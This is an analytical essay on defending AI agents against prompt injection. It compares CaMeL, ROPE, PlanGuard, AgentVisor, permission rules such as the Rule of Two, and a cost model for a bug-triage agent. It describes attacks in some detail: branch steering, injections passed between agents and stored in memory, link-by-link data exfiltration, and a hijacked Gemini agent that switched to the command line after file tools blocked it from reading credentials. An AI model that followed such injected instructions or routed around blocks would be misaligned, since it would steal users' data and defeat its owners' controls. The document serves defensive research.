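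The two-model design, which Willison proposed in 2023, separates the agent's planning from its reading. A privileged model receives the user's request and calls the tools, but never sees text from outside. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. When the quarantined model finds an email address on a web page, ordinary software stores the address under a name such as VAR. The privileged model can then ask to send an email to VAR without seeing the address, and the software fills it in when it makes the call.

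Either design would stop both versions of the caterer's attack. The user asked for a summary of the morning's messages, so the plan's only steps are to read the mail and summarise it. The model that reads the caterer's email may well adopt the goal of getting the guest list, but it can't search the drive or share a file. In the formula for expected damage, adoption may stay high, but completion drops to zero for any goal that needs a tool call outside the plan. A more competent model doesn't help the caterer, because the planning was finished before any model read the email.

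### One task followed through CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, combines the two-model design with labels that record where each piece of data came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works with a short example plan. A user wants to tell Bob about a meeting at 3 pm, and Bob's address is somewhere in a team chat.

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program of three lines, written in a restricted form of Python. The program reads the messages in a chat channel, asks the quarantined model for Bob's email address, and sends "Meeting at 3pm" to that address.
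2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line. It labels the messages with their source and with the people who may read them.
3. The quarantined model reads the messages and returns an address. The interpreter stores the address as a variable and labels it as coming from the chat.
4. Before the interpreter sends the message, it runs a policy. This is a short function that looks at the tool, the values passed to it and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

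Suppose an attacker posts a false address for Bob in the channel. The attacker can't add a fourth line to the program, but the quarantined model may return the false address. A policy that accepts only recipients from trusted sources would deny the call. It would also deny a call with the correct address, because that address comes from the same channel.

Policies like this account for many of the tasks that CaMeL fails. Nikolaou and colleagues ran it with Claude Haiku 4.5 on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, without any attacks, and it completed 49. In 22 of the 48 failures, the program didn't do what the user wanted. Policies blocked at least 17 of the other 26 and probably most of the rest.

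CaMeL's policies apply to one call at a time, so they can't easily express a rule such as "get approval before disconnecting a computer from the network". Nikolaou and colleagues added a step that checks the whole program against such rules before any of it runs, and sends a program that fails back to the privileged model for repair. The check caught all seven unsafe programs they wrote to test it, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. They chose rules that go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the result doesn't show how often real programs break them.

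### How many attacks CaMeL stops, and at what cost

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against an adaptive attacker. A language model rewrote each injection over six rounds, and its only feedback was how often each version had succeeded. The tests below used 57 of AgentDojo's user tasks and 389 combinations of task and attack. The task figures come from runs without attacks.

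| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL | Tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% | 0% | 66.7% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.7% | 0.3% | 63.2% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 16.5% | 0.5% | 89.5% | 38.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 8.7% | 1.8% | 77.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8% | 0.5% | 70.2% | 40.4% |

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack, but its value depends on how well the model resists attacks without it. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it reduced successful attacks by about one per 100 attempts, and the agent completed about 30 fewer tasks per 100. An owner would accept that loss only for protection against attacks stronger than those tested.

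CaMeL reduces task completion less when the underlying model is stronger. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL without its policies in systems where one agent hands out subtasks to others. On 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance work, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. A more capable model makes an unprotected agent more useful to an attacker, but under CaMeL it helps the owner, because a better planner can foresee more of what its program will have to handle.

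Peters-Gill and colleagues also split AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attack cases on each model. CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. No attack succeeded on GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, though the researchers warn that it might fail against stronger attacks.

*The Devil is in the Context* (November 2026) reports similar results from a smaller test. Newly generated attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence and 2.5% of the time with CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 27.5% of the tasks. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove injected instructions, let 7.5% of attacks through and completed 90% of the tasks. These percentages are consistent with a set of 40 cases, in which 2.5% would be one successful attack and 7.5% would be three. A difference of two attacks is too small to show which defence is more secure, but the difference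 in completed tasks is large.

### Tasks that need a new plan halfway

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something, so they wrote 60 tasks that all require it. The new tasks involve shopping, GitHub and daily errands, and take about seven steps on average. They include helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first.

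Without a defence, GPT-4o completed 53% of these tasks, and 38% of attacks on it succeeded. With CaMeL, it completed no tasks and no attack succeeded, and the same was true of the other three models in the main comparison. An agent that completes no tasks is trivially secure, so an attack success rate means little without the number of tasks completed.

Most of the task failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues reported also happened because the model had committed to a program before it saw any data. In some cases, one agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead. The program that received the data didn't account for the different dates.

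A planner can partly make up for this by preparing for more situations. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues applied the two-model design to agents that work through a computer's screen. The planner can't see the screen, so it writes a branch for each situation it can foresee, such as a cookie banner or a login page. Its programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo. This approach kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) leaves open how such a planner should recover from a state it didn't foresee.

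### What hostile text can still change

A program with many branches gives an attacker a new target. Foerster and colleagues describe "branch steering", in which hostile content makes the program take a branch that the planner wrote for another purpose. They put a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The program contained a routine for closing cookie banners, so the quarantined model located the fake one, and the agent clicked it and landed on the attacker's site without departing from its plan.

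To catch this, the researchers considered comparing the screen with the page's underlying code or asking a second model to confirm what the first had found. They then built attacks aimed at the weaknesses of each method.

Branch steering requires much more of the attacker than a goal-only injection does. Foerster and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the user's task and the agent's tools and can roughly predict the program. The attacker has to find a harmful path through a plan they didn't write, which is the kind of work a hijacked agent would otherwise do for them.

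Labels can also miss some of an attacker's influence. Suppose a program sends a report to one of two colleagues, depending on whether an email contains the word "urgent". The user supplied both addresses, so both count as trusted, but whoever wrote the email decides which colleague gets the report. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter misses some such dependencies, and that their own extension inherits the flaw.

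### Withdrawing tools and tracing values

Another design removes an agent's dangerous tools when it reads something untrusted. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), Dongol gives the example of Alice, who asks an agent to summarise an email. The agent has already looked up her account number and can fetch web pages. The email contains an instruction to fetch a page on the attacker's site, with the account number in the address. If the software removes the web tool when the agent opens the email, any attempt to fetch the page fails.

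Dongol calls this a fence and used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove what it guarantees. The proof compares the agent with an imaginary one that follows the same plan but never obeys untrusted text. If, by the first untrusted read, the software has permanently withdrawn every tool that an injection could call, an injection reveals nothing to the attacker that the imaginary agent wouldn't also reveal. Suppose Alice lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An injection that obtains only the calendar adds no leak, because a genuine request would have obtained it too, but one that also obtains a password reset code does add a leak.

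The agent must lose its sending tool before it reads the hostile email, or the injection can act before the tool is removed. Even a restriction imposed before the agent looks up a new secret is too late if the agent already had other private data in memory.

The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. It covers only leaks, so it doesn't rule out a deleted file or a payment that reveals nothing. It also requires the agent to fix its plan before reading untrusted text, which excludes most current agents. A fence can also make an agent less useful, since an agent that loses its email tool when it opens a message can't reply to that message.

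Tracing the values passed to each tool may require a smaller trade-off. ROPE, one of the ten defences that Ma and colleagues tested, lets the agent replan but allows a sensitive value, such as a payment recipient, only if it can trace the value back to the user. Ma and colleagues ran their adaptive attacks on the AgentDyn tasks against ROPE and two other defences, Progent and DRIFT. Progent limits which tools the agent may use and updates the limits as the work proceeds. DRIFT makes a plan first and has a language model judge any departures from it.

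| Defence | Tasks completed, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 59.1% | 36.7% | 50.5% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 12.7% | 1.7% | 4.1% |
| DRIFT | 18.3% | 7.7% | 18.3% | 5.9% |
| ROPE | 43.3% | 2.9% | 25.0% | 0.7% |

With ROPE, agents still completed most of their tasks, and nearly all the attacks failed. No other design in these tests achieved both when the agent had to replan. But Ma also led the work on ROPE, so the result needs independent replication. If it holds, ROPE could help against goal-only injections. An agent under ROPE could still plan the caterer's attack and find the guest list, but the final call to share the file should fail because the outside address came from the caterer's email, not the user.

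### Checking each action against the request

Other defences leave the agent as it is and inspect its tool calls. *PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026) uses a separate planner that sees only the user's request and the list of tools, and produces a set of expected actions. PlanGuard allows a call that exactly matches an expected action and blocks a call to any tool that isn't in the set. If the tool is in the set but the details of the call differ, a language model decides whether the difference is harmless.

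Gong and Deng tested this on the 1,054 cases of InjecAgent, a benchmark of injections in tool output. They used DeepSeek-V3.2 and instructed the agent to obey any command in the tool output, so that its own refusals wouldn't hide the effect of the defence. The defence cut the attack success rate from 72.8% to 0%. The exact comparison alone also stopped every attack, but it blocked 27 to 38% of harmless actions. Adding the language model lowered false alarms to 1.49%.

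Each InjecAgent case covers only one step, and false alarms could add up over longer tasks. If they occurred independently at 1.49% per action, they would interrupt about 26% of tasks with 20 actions. PlanGuard also can't check a value that the user never supplied. From the request "pay the bill in the email", the planner can derive that the agent should make a payment, but not the amount or the recipient.

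*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to check whether each call uses a tool that suits the assistant's role, serves the user's goal, and matches the details the user specified. This model receives the user's request and a cleaned-up record of earlier steps, but not the outside text itself. If a call fails a check, AgentVisor sends the agent an explanation of what was wrong and lets it try once more.

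Ying and colleagues tested AgentVisor against indirect injection using 629 attack cases from AgentDojo. With GPT-4o as the agent, six of their seven attacks succeeded less than 4% of the time even without a defence, so those six show little about how well AgentVisor works. AgentVisor cut the seventh attack's success rate from 45.1% to 0.7% and raised the share of user tasks completed under that attack from 58% to 64%. Without attacks, the agent completed 85% of tasks with or without AgentVisor. The checks made ordinary tasks take about 1.4 times as long.

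The second try keeps AgentVisor useful. When Ying and colleagues blocked bad calls without allowing a second try, the agent completed only 13% of its users' tasks under attack, compared with 67% when it could correct itself. But AgentVisor runs the corrected call without checking it, so an agent still pursuing the attacker's goal could use its second try for another harmful action.

Both defences rely on a language model's judgement for the harder decisions, which attackers can adapt to. Gong and Deng only argue that adaptive attacks would be difficult. Ying and colleagues tried injections that told the checker to ignore its instructions, and none succeeded. Ma and colleagues tested neither defence, but one of the ten they did test, DRIFT, also relies on a model's judgement. Their adaptive attacker more than doubled attack success against DRIFT on AgentDojo, for example from 3.9% to 9.0%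 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### How goal-only injections would fare

None of these evaluations tests goal-only injections separately, so any claim about how the designs affect them is an inference. Designs that fix the plan first should work as well against goal-only injections as against others, because no model with tools reads the injection, however the attacker words it.

Defences that check each action are less predictable. A script that names an unrelated tool is easy to catch, but an agent pursuing a goal can look for another route, perhaps through calls that each seem reasonable. AgentVisor tells the agent which rule it broke, which could help a hijacked agent as much as an honest one. PlanGuard's language model also reads the agent's reasons for a call, and a more competent agent can probably give more convincing reasons. A proper test would let a capable agent work towards the attacker's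 goal for many steps to see whether it gets past the checks.

The closest evidence comes from Ma and colleagues, who sorted AgentDojo's user requests by how precisely they specified the work. Without a defence, adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 32% of the time when the user had specified everything and 79% of the time when the user had left the choice of action to outside text. An example of the latter is a request to do everything on an online to-do list, where an injection only has to look like another item.

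Filters that screen for suspicious text also did worst on open-ended requests. Attacks got past one of them, PIGuard, in 54% of the open-ended cases and 17% of the fully specified ones. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the attack success rate at or below 11% for every type of request. However, only 24 cases were open-ended.

### Text that passes between agents and sessions

CaMeL protects a planner only if everything the planner reads can be trusted, and messages from other agents may not be trustworthy. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL. A user asked the system to summarize job applicants and send the summary to Julie on Slack. One agent fetched the records from a database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent never read the records, but its program pasted the summary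 into a request to the third agent, which handled messages. That agent's planner treated the request as coming from its user and added a step that emailed the data to the attacker.

This resembles the attacks on coding harnesses in which delegation turned a file's contents into a user's message. To prevent it, Peters-Gill and colleagues gave agents separate channels for instructions and data. Software keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instruction channel, and the receiving planner can pass the data on without reading it. This removed the last successful attacks in their tests but lowered task completion on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 points.

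Memory can cause the same problem in later sessions. If an agent saves a note about a hostile email, a planner that starts by loading its notes may read the attacker's words before it plans. In the AgentCore attack, instructions in an agent's long-term memory took effect when it later worked for somebody else. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that an agent's earlier conversations may contain text derived from untrusted data, and advise keeping that text out of later ones. An agent that remembers nothing it reads is less useful, so saved notes would need to carry labels, as variables do in CaMeL. The CaMeL results above don't measure how well that would work.

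### Training models to resist

A model trained to ignore injections can still change its plan as it works. Li and colleagues tested Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B that Meta trained this way. It completed 55% of the AgentDyn tasks, while CaMeL completed none. However, 9% of the attacks on it in AgentDyn succeeded, compared with 1.9% in AgentDojo. The attacks used a template from 2024, so an attacker who adapted their approach would probably succeed more often.

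Training a model to resist injected goals makes it adopt them less often, though how much less depends on the attack. A fixed plan rules out certain actions even if the model adopts every injected goal. An owner can use both by running a trained model inside CaMeL, which reduces task completion less for leading models than for weaker ones.

### Asking people to approve actions

An agent can also ask its user before it does anything important. The protection this gives depends partly on what the user approves. In one of Dongol's examples, Alice approves a reply to an email, which lets the agent use its sending tool once. The hijacked agent sends her private data to the attacker instead of her reply. If Alice's approval covers only the exact message, the agent can't use it to send anything else. A small leak remains, because an attacker who can time the messages may learn whether the private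 data happens to match the reply.

Requiring approval also interrupts the work people delegate to agents. In the AgentDyn tests, agents often stopped to ask for confirmation and completed far fewer tasks as a result, so Li and colleagues had to instruct them to finish without asking.

People may also stop reading the requests. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded users could approve unsafe actions, but they don't measure this risk. The RedTeamCUA results for Operator don't settle the question, because they rest on the assumption that users heed its confirmation requests and alarms. The evidence for approval fatigue among users of agents is therefore thin, though the concern is reasonable. If an assistant asked for approval 50 times a day and one request in 1,000 were hostile, its user would see a hostile request about once every 20 days. A user who had come to read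 only one request in five would miss it 80% of the time.

A competent agent could make a bad request harder to spot by giving a sensible reason for it, so a user needs to see where the details came from as well as the agent's explanation. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that tracking the flow of data could make human checks more efficient. In the example with Bob, if the user had typed the address, the interpreter could send the message without asking for approval. If the address came from the chat, the interpreter could show the user the address and the chat message that contained it.

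## Choosing what an exposed agent may do

Nearly all owners decide which tools, data and credentials an agent gets, though few can rebuild it around a fixed plan. Those permissions limit h, the harm term in the formula for expected damage, and that limit matters more as models improve.

### Least privilege

Under the oldest rule, least privilege, a program gets only the access its task requires. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, adds that an agent should lose any extra rights as soon as it finishes the subtask that needed them. One of its examples of excessive access is a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

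Least privilege applies to permissions one at a time, so it can allow a dangerous combination. A coding agent, for example, may need private code, a command line and a way to publish its work. The rule is also hard to apply to a general assistant, whose owner doesn't know in advance what it will have to do. In one of the guidance's scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts for convenience, and never reviews that access. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because they show the agent's own identity on every action.

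### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) defines the trifecta as access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker may have written, and a way to send information out. An attacker needs all three to steal data this way, so removing any one prevents the theft, however well the agent plans. Willison thinks the way to send information out is usually the easiest to remove without making the agent much less useful. One GitHub integration had all three in a single tool. It could read public issues that anyone could file, access private repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that could carry the private data out.

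The trifecta only covers theft. An agent that deletes a database or pays a false invoice doesn't have to send any data to the attacker. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) therefore widens the third property. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

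An agent that needs all three should not work without supervision, which for Meta means human approval or another reliable check. Meta gives the example of an email assistant that receives spam with instructions to forward the whole inbox. The owner can remove A by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, B by running it without real data, or C by letting it send mail only to trusted recipients or only after a person has checked the draft. Removing C would also have stopped the caterer from getting the guest list.

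Two properties can still be enough to do damage. An agent with A and C but no private data could post fraudulent links under its owner's name. Meta says the rule targets the most serious consequences and supplements least privilege. The rule also lets an agent switch pairs during a session. For example, an agent could browse the web, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. That prevents theft, but hostile text from the web is still in the agent's context, so the agent could damage internal records unless it also loses the ability to change them.

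David C repeats a stricter proposal, from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of anyone whose text it processes. An assistant that opened a stranger's email could then do only what its owner would let the stranger do. The agent's planning skill would be of little help to the attacker, because the agent would have no access that the attacker lacked. However, The Record notes that the proposal's author expected it to "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

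### Channels that nobody listed

The trifecta and the Rule of Two work only if the owner correctly counts an agent's capabilities, and a tool's name is a poor guide to what it can do. In July 2026 Willison described an attack by Ayush Paul on the Claude chatbot. Claude could open only web addresses that the user had typed, that its search tool had returned or that appeared on a page it had already opened. This stopped an injection from making it put private data into a new address. Paul built a site with a link for every letter of the alphabet, each leading to another set of links, and told Claude to find the user's profile one letter at a time. The sequence of visits spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. A list of permissions would show this tool as only reading web pages, but it could also send private data to an attacker. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following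 links on the pages it fetches.

Willison records two similar cases from 2026. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could connect only to approved domains, but these included the domain for Anthropic's own API. Researchers planted text containing an attacker's API key, and the agent uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its user without approval. Those emails could include images from outside servers, so opening an email could send data to an attacker.

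Researchers found all of these routes, and the agents only followed them. In a case from November 2025, the agent found part of the route itself. Google's coding tool Antigravity blocked its agent, which was running on Gemini, from opening certain protected files, including one that held cloud credentials. A web page posing as a technical guide contained instructions to collect those credentials and send them to an outside address. The agent tried two file-reading tools, and both were blocked. It then reasoned that the command line might not have the same restriction and planned to print the file that way. Willison's summary of the instructions doesn't mention the block, so an agent that could only follow a script would have stopped when the file-reading tools failed.

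An owner should therefore work out, for each valuable item, which sequences of tool calls could send it outside or damage it. Blocks also work better when they are enforced below the tools rather than inside them. For example, a network rule that allows only listed destinations applies to every tool, including any the agent writes. The Cowork case shows that the list also needs care, because an approved destination may accept uploads to anyone's account.

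### Capabilities in turn

Running code is the broadest permission, because it lets an agent make tools its owner never gave it. A scripted command fails if the program it calls is missing, but a competent agent can install the program or write a substitute. CAISI highlighted that hijacked agents often succeeded at downloading and running a malicious script, which could enable many other attacks. The most effective restriction is to run code on a disposable machine with no network connection and nothing worth stealing, but even this can fail. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns that agents may find weaknesses in the controls around them and escape, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

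An attacker writing a script has to specify where a key is, but a competent agent can search for keys, work out what each one opens and use one to reach the next. The best protection is to keep keys out of the agent's environment. Separate software can add the key to each approved request, so a hijacked agent may still misuse the service but can't pass the key to an attacker the way the public agent did in the AgentCore break-in. If an agent must hold keys, Willison recommends limiting them to non-production accounts with strict spending limits.

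Once hijacked, a competent agent that can send messages can choose its victims, write to each about something real and answer their questions, whereas a script can send only what its author prepared. Limiting the agent to a fixed list of recipients prevents most of this harm. Restricting messages to plain text also blocks the image-based attack that worked on Copilot Cowork.

An agent that can spend money may be able to avoid checks that would catch a script. It could look up the approval threshold, split a large sum into payments below it and imitate a regular supplier's invoice. A limit on the day's total is therefore stronger than a limit on each payment, and a list of approved payees that the agent can't edit is stronger still. Such a list would have stopped the $10,000 fraud in the earlier example.

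Memory can defeat the Rule of Two because the rule applies to one session at a time. One session may read hostile mail and save a note, and a later session that reads no outside mail may load the note and send messages. Each session seems to have only two properties, unless the owner counts the note as a change of state in the first session or as untrusted input in the second. A scripted attack can save only the text it contains, but a competent agent can write a note that looks like one of the user's preferences. The most useful restriction is to stop any session that has read outside text from writing to memory that a more privileged session will load. Brodt and colleagues also describe delayed injections that wait for a harmless cue, such as the user saying thanks, to get past designs that forbid replanning immediately after a read.

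An agent that can create other agents can divide an attack into parts that each look harmless, or pass the attack to an agent with more access. A new agent should therefore get no permission that its creator lacks, and the software that runs it should treat it as having read everything its creator read. ASD's ACSC also advises owners to stop agents from changing their own privileges and to set an expiry time for every delegation.

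An owner can't remove offensive security skill by withdrawing a tool, because the skill belongs to the model. A script may contain an attack on one known flaw, but a skilled model can look for flaws in its sandbox and in any machine it can reach, which makes all the other restrictions less reliable. Cutting the agent off from other machines removes most of the harm. Owners should also keep outside text away from models that lack their developer's usual safeguards against hacking.

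Blocking unlisted network destinations is probably the most effective single measure for most exposed agents, because stealing data, leaking keys and attacking other machines all require a connection.

### An agent that triages bug reports

Suppose a software company uses an agent to sort the bug reports that anyone can file on its website. The agent adopts 2% of injected goals and completes each step of an attack 99% of the time. All the numbers in this example are invented.

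| Configuration | What the agent may do | Attacker's most damaging goal | Steps | Completion | Harm | Expected damage per hostile report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | Run code with internet access, read private code, use the key for publishing releases | Publish a malicious version of the product | 30 | 74% | $400,000 | $5,900 |
| Sandbox | Run public code on a disposable machine without network or keys, post comments through separate software | Post a fraudulent link in an official comment | 5 | 95% | $1,000 | $19 |
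| Labels only | Choose a label from a fixed list | Hide a serious bug | 1 | 99% | $50 | $1 |

The sandbox removes over 99% of the expected damage, entirely by lowering the harm. Completion goes up, because the attacks that remain are shorter.

The sandbox figure assumes that the sandbox has no gaps. If there is a 1% chance that someone overlooked a route from it to the private systems, and the agent can use that route as easily as it could with full access, expected damage rises by $59, to $78. The company would do better to spend its time looking for such routes than checking comments for bad links.

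Restrictions also reduce how much useful work the agent can do. Suppose it saves $15 of staff time per report with full access, $12 in the sandbox, where it can't test the bug against private code, and $3 if it only applies labels. If one report in 10,000 is hostile, full access costs 59 cents per report in expected damage and is still the best choice on average. The sandbox becomes better once about one report in 2,000 is hostile. Attackers control that rate, though, and one person can file hundreds of reports. A small company might also not survive a single $400,000 loss, whatever the average. Labels-only becomes better than the sandbox only once about one report in nine is hostile, even allowing for the possible gap in the sandbox.

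### The model is a permission too

The company could use a weaker model instead. Suppose this one completes each step 90% of the time but adopts 8% of injected goals:

| Configuration | Damage with the weaker model | Damage with the stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | $1,400 | $5,900 |
| Sandbox | $47 | $19 |
| Labels only | $4 | $1 |

With full access, the weaker model is safer because it finishes only about 4% of the 30-step attacks it starts. In the other two configurations, it is more dangerous because it starts more attacks than the stronger model, and almost any model can finish a short one. The company benefits from the stronger model's resistance to hijacking only after removing the dangerous permissions.

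GPT-5-Nano's results in the INFUSE tests showed that weaker models do not always adopt more injected goals, so an owner has to measure adoption in their own harness. Having a weak model read outside text for a stronger one helps only if the weak model can pass on only fixed fields, such as a label or a number, because a written summary could carry the injection.

Now suppose the company starts with the weaker model and full access, and its supplier replaces the model with the stronger one. Expected damage more than quadruples, even though adoption falls by three quarters and permissions stay the same. An owner should treat such an upgrade like a request for new permissions. ASD's ACSC recommends testing agents across changes of model, tools and access, and using the results to decide whether to extend or reduce their autonomy.

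One useful test is to give the new model an attacker's objective in a copy of the agent's environment, which may reveal attack routes that nobody listed. A separate test, using injections written for the new model, is needed to see whether it would adopt an attacker's objective.

### The case against strict separation

Some developers think models and automated checks are becoming good enough to make strict separation unnecessary. On August 14, 2026, auto mode, in which software decides whether to block an action, became Anthropic's default for new sessions on most Claude Code plans. According to Willison, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test it on 72 injection scenarios Anthropic had not seen. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

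Anthropic also published a test of human approval, in which each of 1,053 paid testers was asked partway through a session to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of the commands. The test doesn't show whether the others were tired, careless or too trusting, but it is much stronger evidence against relying on approval than the tests of agent designs are. It is also a serious problem for the Rule of Two, which relies on human approval when an agent needs all three properties.

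None of the 720 attempts succeeded, but some future attacks still could. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.4%, at the 95% confidence level. If repeated attempts at the same scenario tend to end the same way, it is better to count the 72 scenarios instead, which raises the limit to about 4%. For the triage agent with full access, a success rate of 0.4% would mean expected damage of $1,600 per hostile report, far more than in the sandbox. For a hobbyist with $500 at stake, the expected damage would be $2, so strict separation would hardly be worth the trouble.

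Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval but wants more independent evidence that it stops injections. He gives the example of a software package whose instructions say to download model files before running the tests. The download tool is malicious and steals the user's data. He doubts that any automatic check could catch this, since the command looks like routine set-up. He has long argued that even 99% protection is a failing grade in security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%.

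OpenAI's optional Lockdown Mode, which became available for personal accounts in June 2026, limits the outgoing connections that ChatGPT could use to leak data. Injections can still affect an answer, but the limits don't depend on a model's judgement. OpenAI's head of security said the mode was not meant for everyone, because it makes the product less useful, but recommended it for people whose work or data puts them at higher risk. This seems a sensible way to divide users, provided they know which group they are in. David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for systems that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

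### Current guidance

Government advice is more cautious than most commercial practice. ASD's ACSC and its partners, including the NCSC, tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. In August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions, the NCSC published interim advice, which formal guidance will replace. As Mascellino reports, it tells organisations to decide before deploying a system how much autonomy it needs, and not to rely solely on safeguards built into the model or the agent's software. For riskier uses, it recommends a sandbox, network access that is off by default, a separate identity for each agent, short-lived credentials and a way to stop the agent immediately. It also tells organisations to keep checking whether an agent's autonomy is still proportionate to the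 risk they will accept.

CAISI recommends measuring attack success separately for each malicious task, because an average hides the difference between a harmless email and a mass theft of files. This amounts to estimating both h and the success rate for each goal. The centre, now called CAISSI, helped write NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). That document covers agents that take significant actions nobody instructed. Its definition excludes actions directed by an adversary, so it doesn't cover hijacked agents, but its advice on monitoring, shutdown and containment would still help.

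OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security advice for software developers, ranks prompt injection first among the risks to applications built on language models. ASD's ACSC recommends OWASP's lists for working out how an attacker might threaten an agent, but says the 2025 list focuses on model weaknesses and may miss some attacks specific to agents. OWASP now has a separate top 10 for agentic applications.

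David C advises organisations to log failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts to get an injection right. A competent agent can make those attempts itself in a single run, as Gemini did when Antigravity twice blocked it from opening the protected file. Both blocks came before any data left the machine, so software that cut off the agent's access to the command line after the first block could have prevented the theft.
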